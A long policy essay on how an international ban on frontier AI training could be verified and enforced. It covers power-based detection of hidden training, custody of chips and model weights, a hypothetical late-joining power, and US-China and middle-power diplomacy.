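Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from the ordinary running of finished models. The two produce different patterns of power use. During training, a chip makes predictions, works backwards to find how each weight (the numbers that make up the model) should change, and then updates the weights. Memory speed usually limits the update, so the chip's power use briefly drops. A chip that is only answering questions never updates the weights, so it doesn't show this drop.

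Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used software to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. It was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43 to 87 per cent accurate on the hardest disguised cases. The readings also pass through software that the chips' owner controls, so checking a government this way would require chips that cannot report false readings, which do not yet exist.

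An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The most effective disguise mixed ordinary use with a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model. Their software caught it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent of the time once they added a rule that looked for a drop in power. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, even when they escaped detection.

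In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU during permitted work, and a monitor flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

But the owner can spoil the recordings used to set the monitor's alarm level. When Kimpson mixed about 90 seconds of training into the half-hour of recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. A routine test would not have revealed the fault, because the monitor still detected open training and raised no extra false alarms. Inspectors would have to control what runs on the chip while they make the recordings.

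False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If each of a million chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 110,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, because a large run needs many chips at once, but a cheat could then try to evade detection by spreading the work thinly.

Inspectors might instead measure a site's total electricity use and ask whether the declared work explains it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this alone is weak evidence. The energy a calculation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, which the owner chooses. An owner can do the declared work with less electricity and use the rest for something else. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, inspectors using only a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in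 its declared format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster format. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and check the chip's settings, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent in the best case.

Even 5.9 per cent is a lot for a leading power. If the same figure held for a million H100s, the hidden computation would equal the output of 59,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours. A power meter can therefore support other checks but cannot replace them.

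Re-running declared work raises a problem of secrecy, since a company would not want a rival's inspectors to see its models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a way to supply it with evidence, though nobody has built it:

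1. A device on every cable into and out of the data centre computes a hash of everything that passes, like the hashes that would seal records of drone attacks.
2. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors ask for randomly chosen records, which the trusted data centre checks against the hashes and re-runs.

If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 would expose at least one false record 96 per cent of the time. The device would not prevent secret training inside the building, but it would make the result hard to send out over the cables. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the result out on a disk.

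A cruder measure would limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the much larger stream of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this possible with minor changes to existing equipment.

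*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, so work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around most of the technical layers until research has gone much further. Until then, inspectors would need to stay on site, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

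### What a late joiner would have to undo

Suppose a training ban takes effect in 2028 with MIRI's limits, and an invented leading power, Ostrenia, joins in 2032. Ostrenia has a million H100s and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the limit. It has also published the weights of an older model trained with ten times the limit, and its researchers have spent four years improving their methods.

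The chips are the easiest to deal with. Their nearest nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant, which has peaceful uses but can also make material for a bomb. In one respect they are easier to account for than South Africa's uranium, because each chip has a serial number, whereas inspectors had to estimate how much uranium was lost as waste. But small errors still matter. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of Ostrenia's chips, the missing 10,000, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could reach the legal limit in about three days, though they would need about two and a half years to repeat the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run.

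With a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the weights of the unpublished model are a one-terabyte file that fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Inspectors could prove that a particular disk no longer held the file by making Ostrenia fill the whole disk with random data they supplied, and then reading the data back, but they could not prove that nobody had made another copy during the previous four years.

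Bomb designs raise the same difficulty. Inspectors had South Africa's weapons papers burned in the desert, but they could not know whether someone had photocopied a page. That risk was tolerable because a design is useless without many kilograms of enriched uranium. But model weights are a finished product that needs little equipment to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold Ostrenia's model. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored, so a hidden copy could run, slowly, on equipment that inspectors would have no reason to visit. The same 16 chips, running at full speed for 73 days, could also give it 10^23 FLOP of further training, the most the draft allows for an existing model.

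Publishing a model cannot be undone. The closest equivalent is the public formula for mustard gas, but a chemist still has to make the gas, whereas anyone with enough chips can run the model. Ostrenia could publish its best model just before joining. A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose offers a partial defence. A drafter could go further and make the opening of talks conditional on a promise not to publish.

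Researchers would still know the methods, as South Africa's bomb-makers did after their country dismantled its weapons. Nuclear treaties do not require scientists to forget what they know. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Japan, Europe and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and Ostrenia's new partners could do the same for its researchers.

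However, know-how is more dangerous under a training ban than under a nuclear ban. A nuclear scientist still needs the same amount of uranium, whereas a better training method reduces the computation needed. If Ostrenia had kept improving at the historical rate of a factor of three a year while members had stopped, four years of research would have made its training 81 times as efficient. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP in Ostrenia would then match a run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP using 2028 methods. Members would have to lower the limit for everyone or stop Ostrenia from using what it had learned.

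MIRI's list of approved training methods would help only on monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that reviews of training methods cannot cover small secret data centres, where researchers could keep developing new methods.

### Disarming first or joining first

If the training ban copied the nuclear ban treaty's two routes, each would give inspectors different evidence about Ostrenia:

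| Duty | If Ostrenia disarms first | If Ostrenia joins first |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap the chips | Inspectors compare the remains with sales and electricity records | Inspectors count working chips and watch the destruction |
| Stop forbidden training | Inspectors can only search for hidden chips | Inspectors can confirm that declared chips are off, and partly check those in use |
| Delete the unpublished model | No proof | Proof for declared disks only |
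| Withdraw the published model | Impossible | Impossible |
| End forbidden research | Interviews and informants | The same, plus reviews of code on monitored chips |

Disarming first would give the other members more time to react if Ostrenia changed its mind. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But the chips would already be scrap when inspectors arrived, and the Super Micro case suggests that an owner could easily mix in replicas. Ostrenia would have to keep every serial number and let a foreign laboratory examine a random sample of the remains.

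Joining first gives better evidence, but the nuclear treaty's timetable would be far too slow for a training ban. In the 90 days between accession and entry into force, a million H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Ostrenia's largest training run used. The nuclear treaty then allows another 60 days to submit a plan. Ostrenia's chips would exceed the legal limit in 42 minutes, so a ban that began with a declaration and sent inspectors weeks later would give Ostrenia time to train one more model.

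Inspectors should therefore be in the data centres before Ostrenia deposits its accession, and all large training should stop on the day it does. Destroying the servers could be quick. A million chips, at eight per server, fill 125,000 servers, and shredding 1,000 servers a day would take 125 working days. Ostrenia could keep a few servers for inspectors to test, as South Africa kept some numbered parts from its bombs.

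### Keeping the chips

At 2025 prices, a million H100s cost about $31 billion. They would also run much of Ostrenia's ordinary AI, from customer service to medical software, so few governments would agree to destroy them all. Members would probably have to accept a less drastic measure.

Freezing is the simplest alternative. Inspectors would cut the power at the site's main connection, seal the switches and install cameras. A million working H100s draw about a gigawatt, so other governments would have a good chance of noticing if the chips came back on. But a freeze is easy to reverse. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals on the plutonium programme it had frozen in 1994, covered the cameras and expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and within months it restarted its reactor. Ostrenia could repeat its largest training run within about nine days of turning the power back on, so the other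 members would need to agree on their response before the freeze began.

Foreign custody would put the chips beyond Ostrenia's reach. After the Soviet collapse, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus sent the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia. Syria later let foreign ships carry away its declared chemicals. Ostrenia could send part of its stock to a country that it and the other members trust, and use the chips there over a network. It would lose control of machines its economy relied on, and the host could cut off its access in a dispute. Splitting the chips among several hosts would reduce that risk.

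Custody can also apply to the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to prevent a model from leaving one data centre and then watching that site closely. Large models are slow to smuggle out. If a device like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed left a hidden channel of one kilobyte a second, a terabyte would take almost 32 years to extract. This would work well for a model that had been in custody since its creation. For Ostrenia's model, it would secure one copy but would not account for any others.

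Monitored use would let Ostrenia keep its chips at home and run approved models under inspection. Japan has a similar arrangement for its separated plutonium, several tonnes of which, enough for many bombs, are under IAEA safeguards. Monitored use is the most practical arrangement for most of Ostrenia's needs. Connection limits would make it safer, because inspectors can check them without reading anyone's data. Monitored use depends on the tools for detecting hidden training, so a cautious treaty might at first let Ostrenia run only as many chips as inspectors could watch and keep the rest frozen.

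The hardest case is a model that is dangerous just to run. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive controls. Inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model to do, including whether it was designing a better successor. Ostrenia could not prove it had deleted the model, but members could limit how many copies it ran. At 16 chips per copy, a million chips could run 62,500 copies at once, while an unmonitored cluster could run one.

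## A training ban that the United States or China does not join

Ostrenia, the invented power in the last section, joined a training ban four years late, but the United States or China might never join. If one of them stayed out, how much the ban slowed the most advanced AI would depend mainly on which country it was.

### The delay a partial ban would buy

By Epoch AI's measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Suppose a training ban takes effect in January 2028, and that without it American companies would build a dangerous model in January 2029.

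If China joins the ban and the United States does not, American companies still build the model in January 2029. If the United States joins and China does not, Chinese companies build it about seven months later, in August. The ban therefore delays the model by roughly as long as the country outside it lags behind the leader. If both join, the date depends on the next closest country. Scher and colleagues think that country would catch up in a couple of years. They estimate that an American pause alone would cause a delay of about six months.

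The table combines these estimates with the shares of the world's AI computing capacity from The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

| Who stays out | Computing capacity outside the ban | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | About 75% or more | Almost none |
| Only China | About 15% | About 7 months |
| Both | About 90% or more | Almost none |
| Only some other countries | Up to 10% | About 2 years |

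Seven months is about an eighth of the five-year pause that Scher and colleagues fear might be too short.

Other estimates of China's lag differ. Donald Trump said in September that the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but he was boasting to reporters. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). A follower might close that gap in weeks or months, depending on how fast models are improving.

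Even estimates in months depend on the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that companies release models in jumps, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. If a Chinese model scores 150 in December, and American models scored 148 in March and 153 in June, the lag is nine months counted from the March model, six from the June model, and nearly eight using a straight line between them. The blogger prefers to fit smooth lines to the data. All these methods also miss models that companies keep to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead.

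### When the lag is the wrong number

The simple estimate assumes that the outsider keeps progressing as fast as the leader would have done. If the leader would have needed *T* months to build the dangerous model, the outsider is *L* months behind, and it progresses at a fraction *s* of the leader's speed, then:

delay = (*T* + *L*) ÷ *s* − *T*

With the dates above, *T* is 12 and *L* is 7:

| Outsider's speed compared with the leader's | Delay |
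|---|---|
| 125% | 3 months |
| 100% | 7 months |
| 75% | 13 months |
| 50% | 26 months |

Slowing the outsider therefore matters more than how far behind it is. A follower might slow down without any pressure once the leader stops, because it learns from the leader's published research and can test its models against the leader's. If American companies stopped, their Chinese rivals would have to find the next improvements themselves.

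But a country outside the ban could also speed up its AI development. MIRI worries that researchers would move to such countries, and that even a few could make a large difference because so few people can do this work. Chinese companies would also have a chance to take the lead, which might attract more money.

Published models can shrink the lag. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A country with enough chips could start from one of these instead of its own weaker models, so the two years in the first table may be too long. If China stayed out and its companies kept publishing models, people in member states could also download models more capable than any the ban let them train.

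Theft would be worse, because a ban would stop the leader from improving on its best unreleased models, and anyone who stole one would catch up at once. A large model's weights take up only about a terabyte, though the thief would still need chips to improve the model.

### What Washington and Beijing will accept

After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. In June he had signed an executive order that rejected "overly burdensome regulation" of AI, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, although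 he said its harmful elements needed careful management.

Xi, by contrast, called in July for shared rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to work together to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he has not offered to limit training. In September, the Albanian-language Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reported that Washington and Beijing had both dismissed calls to slow down. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* describes China as happy to claim the moral high ground on governance without giving up any capability.

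China's position may be more than rhetoric. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, argues that Beijing would have strong reasons to impose controls if AI hacked state institutions or spread disorder through disinformation, because it cares about social stability as much as about catching up. Lee points to the risk management in China's new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. These worries might well lead Beijing to restrict what its public can use, but it could still train larger models.

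Trump's suspicion also has some basis. Under MIRI's draft treaty, every country would stop at the same limit, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, which is a smaller loss for a government that doubts it can do so. Lee calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both slowed down but neither trusts the other enough to go first.

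Before the September summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, spent about eight hours in New York discussing how their governments could notify each other of AI incidents. Trump and Xi then set up a regular dialogue and a channel for such incidents. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Nobody has defined an AI incident, so an official in Beijing would not know whether to call if a model escaped its test environment.

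The next exchange was due in November. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on the role of humans in military decisions, but China's foreign ministry recorded no specific safety mechanism for AI in general. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders also left their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

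### The September call

On 21 September 2026, during these talks, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, initiated it. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability levels.

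The call is far weaker than a ban. It binds nobody, and it does not specify the levels of capability or create the institution, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes. It does not ask for a slowdown either, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. One signatory, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, had separately asked for a slower pace at the frontier five days earlier, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

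The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call. Eleven of the first 20 countries to endorse it belong to NATO, and no NATO member has joined the TPNW. The group is therefore richer and better connected than the TPNW's members, but it also depends more on American protection and so is less free to act against Washington.

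The signatories include the Netherlands and Germany, whose companies make equipment that every producer of advanced chips needs.

### Refusing chips and the machines that make them

| Input | Main suppliers | Government signed the call at its launch? |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML, the Netherlands | Yes |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | Yes |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | No |
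| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | No |
| Chip-making materials | Companies in Japan and Taiwan, among others | No |
| Refined rare earths | China and a few others | No |

Unlike the TPNW's members, a coalition of these suppliers could withhold a product that the leading powers cannot quickly replace. Trager (2026), who works on international AI governance at Oxford, suggests that countries that regulate AI badly could be refused lithography machines by the Netherlands, optical equipment by Germany, memory by South Korea, and materials by Japan and Taiwan. ASML's lithography machines would be especially hard to replace. Shipping one of its most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

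MIRI's draft would make such refusals a general rule. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment to make them to any non-party. They would also need permission to sell a non-party any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which covers the processors in phones and many in cars. Members could trade AI chips among themselves under supervision, which would give outsiders a reason to join. A non-party could still rent monitored chips over a network, though MIRI says members could end that too.

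These rules would work well against a small country with no chip industry, but much less well against either leading power. The Netherlands might in theory stop sending chipmaking machines to American factories, but ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and Nvidia and other American companies design most of the chips. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan also rely on American forces for their defence, and none of them seems likely to risk that protection over a training limit.

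If the United States joined the ban but China stayed out, the coalition would be much stronger. But China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs. It is also slowly building its own chip industry.

A refusal to sell new chips would also take time to work, because China would keep the chips it already has. If 15 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count belonged to China, it would have about three million. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, they could complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40 per cent of their top speed. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to last only a few years, so a refusal would eventually hurt, but China is only seven months behind. If the dangerous model needs little more computation than today's largest, China could build it before the shortage slowed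 its companies down. If it needs a hundred times more, the refusal could delay China for years.

The United States already uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones. Nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been without the restrictions.

The researchers writing in Mint propose a more drastic version that would treat everyone alike. Their proposal would end production of chips that can train models and allow only chips that run approved ones, for example by building a model's weights into the chip itself. As the old chips wore out, nobody would have the equipment to resume training. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

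This avoids much of the monitoring that every data centre would otherwise need for years. But the researchers' confidence depends partly on the claim that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months to go far beyond today's frontier. If efficiency kept tripling every year, training that takes 300,000 chips today would take fewer than 4,000 after four years. The plan also requires China to stop making its own training chips, so it still depends on China's agreement.

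### Closing markets

*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to use their combined markets as leverage. Companies could sell AI there only after testing their models before release and passing independent audits. This could work even if Washington objected, because companies would have to meet the conditions or lose customers.

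Controlling access to members' markets would work less well for a training ban, because a company could sell an audited model in Europe while training a far more powerful one at home. Members could close that gap by refusing all services from any company that trained above the limit anywhere. They would then lose the best AI models, and their own businesses would have to compete with foreign businesses that still used them. MIRI recommends import bans on AI services from non-parties to stop non-party AI companies from undercutting members' firms, but it expects firms in countries that have not yet joined to lobby against joining.

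American policy weakens the threat further. Andrea Miotti writes in the magazine Persuasion that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a scaled-back version of it called Fable 5, and that Anthropic disabled both. A government willing to stop its companies from selling abroad will not worry much if foreigners refuse to buy.

Trager's proposal would use trade to enforce safety standards rather than a ban. An international body would set the standards, check whether each country's laws met them, and ask members to trade AI technology only with countries that passed. Because laws are public, the body would not need to inspect companies. The standards might require outside evaluations, or allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

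The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. The G7 set it up with one paragraph in a summit declaration instead of a treaty. The task force puts countries with weak rules on grey and black lists, and banks then avoid those countries. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It adopted rules against terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

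The example supports Trager's point about speed more than the idea that a coalition could start without the United States. The United States supported the task force from the beginning, and banks obey its lists largely because they fear heavy fines and the loss of partners that clear payments in dollars. An AI body without the United States could not use the dollar system to enforce its rules and would have to rely on chip suppliers instead. Trager nevertheless thinks that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

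Another weakness of checking laws is that a government can pass a good law and not enforce it. The body would get some information from companies that rent out computing power, but a state that wanted to train in secret would not use them.

### Pooling and competing coalitions

Other middle-power proposals are less confrontational. LaForge and Orr want governments to share testing facilities, pool money for safety research and report incidents to one another. Governments now rely largely on the companies for evidence about dangerous models, and these measures would give them their own. The measures would not make them rivals in frontier AI, since the whole EU has only about 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity.

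India joined neither the September call nor the US-China channel. The Tribune suggests that India should use the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to influence how they define an "incident" or a dangerous level of capability before they settle the terms. India has some bargaining power because both countries want access to its market.

China is also recruiting middle powers. In July it announced the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 38 countries, to help developing countries adopt AI, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. Many of those governments might sympathise with a ban but also want the training and equipment that China offers. A coalition that asks them to give up AI development will need to offer something too, and MIRI suggests access to members' computing clusters for useful applications and help with the costs of monitoring.

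### Stigma

Stigma had little effect on nuclear arsenals, and there is little reason to expect it to restrain a government that thinks AI will decide who leads the world. But private companies build frontier AI, and they depend on customers, investors and a small number of researchers who can leave. The Korea Times reports that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September over what Coxon called the industry's disregard for the risk of human extinction. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower development.

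A ban in force elsewhere could strengthen supporters of a ban inside the United States. Miotti notes that Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, and more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits. Unlike the companies that gave up landmines and cluster munitions, Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business to fall back on, and rivals would take their customers if they stopped. Stigma is therefore more likely to help them support a law that binds everyone than to make either of them stop alone.

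It would have less effect in China, where campaigners and researchers cannot put the same pressure on the government in public.

### Protective actions and the danger of escalation

Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, members may take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, including a non-party, is trying to build superintelligence. They should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If those fail, they may take measures up to and including military force against the hardware.

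The article also requires any action to be necessary and proportionate. Its only purpose can be to stop the dangerous work, so members may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The acting state must explain publicly what it is doing and what would make it stop. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should state openly the conditions under which states would act against a project, because states that believed a project could kill everyone would act whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Clear conditions might deter a project before it started and make it harder for a government to use AI as a pretext. The argument is reasonable for a coalition that includes both leading powers and faces a small holdout.

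If a leading power stays out of the treaty, the clause is much more dangerous. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a non-party could treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Article 51 of the UN Charter, which the draft cites, allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and lawyers dispute whether it ever covers a threat that has not yet appeared. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action. Both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either could lead to the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

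The draft's precedents support the same conclusion. They include the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, all against countries without nuclear weapons. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, it faced sanctions but no attack. The June 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute with Iran, since the United States and Israel attacked the country again eight months later.

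A coalition could also easily make a mistake, because nobody can reliably tell training from ordinary use without entering the data centre, and the evidence against a non-party would come mostly from intelligence. The threat of an attack also gives an outsider a reason to hide its chips and hurry. MIRI itself recognises that a state might race to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it, and that members might then abandon the ban and race too. A coalition would be wiser to rule out force against the United States or China and say so.

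### A ban first, or a deal between the powers first

The TPNW's supporters did not wait for the nuclear-armed states, and a similar group could ban frontier training without the United States and China. Miotti's 2023 treaty would have allowed this, but Miotti has more recently argued for starting with the leading power. The Persuasion article, published in June 2026, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement whose members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence to deter everyone else. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) repeated the call for a prohibition in September.

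If the United States banned training and China did not follow, the delay would be about seven months, plus whatever time the export controls added. Miotti's plan therefore depends on persuading China to join soon afterwards. An American ban might help with that by showing that Washington was not using talk of safety to stay ahead. But an administration that refuses to slow AI development is unlikely to try a ban.

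Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead from the start. Together the two have about 90 per cent of the computing capacity, and most other countries depend on trade with at least one of them, so other countries would find it hard to stay out of a joint ban. A simultaneous start would also address Lee's prisoner's dilemma, since neither would have to go first. But everyone else would have to wait for two governments that both refuse to slow down, and each year better training methods would make a ban harder to verify. The Tribune also fears that a dialogue between the two could become an attempt to make rules for everyone else, which MIRI's draft, with its council of two, would largely do.

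Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now and would start with standards, which governments could agree on within months. Standards are more realistic than either kind of ban, but they would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

The best argument for a ban among middle powers is that it would make a later deal between the United States and China last longer. If those two stopped, the next closest country, probably one with money, researchers and access to chips, might reach the frontier in about two years. Members of the ban would already have promised not to try. They would give up little by joining, because few of them train frontier models now.

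Middle powers still have good reasons not to ban training immediately. Their ban would barely delay frontier AI, and their best researchers might leave for the United States. The nuclear-armed states did not help write the TPNW and show no interest in its terms. The United States and China could easily respond the same way to a training ban drafted without them, especially if it gave them no say in how inspectors would check chips in their data centres.

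Middle powers could instead write a treaty whose parts take effect at different times. Twenty ratifications might be enough to start a register of AI chips, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The limit on training would wait until both the United States and China had ratified, which might take decades, as it has with the nuclear test ban. The chip register would still be useful in the meantime, as the test ban's monitoring network has been, because inspectors will need to know where the chips went if the two powers ever agree. The AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, for which LaForge and Orr want middle powers to prepare a common agenda, would be a sensible place to propose the treaty.
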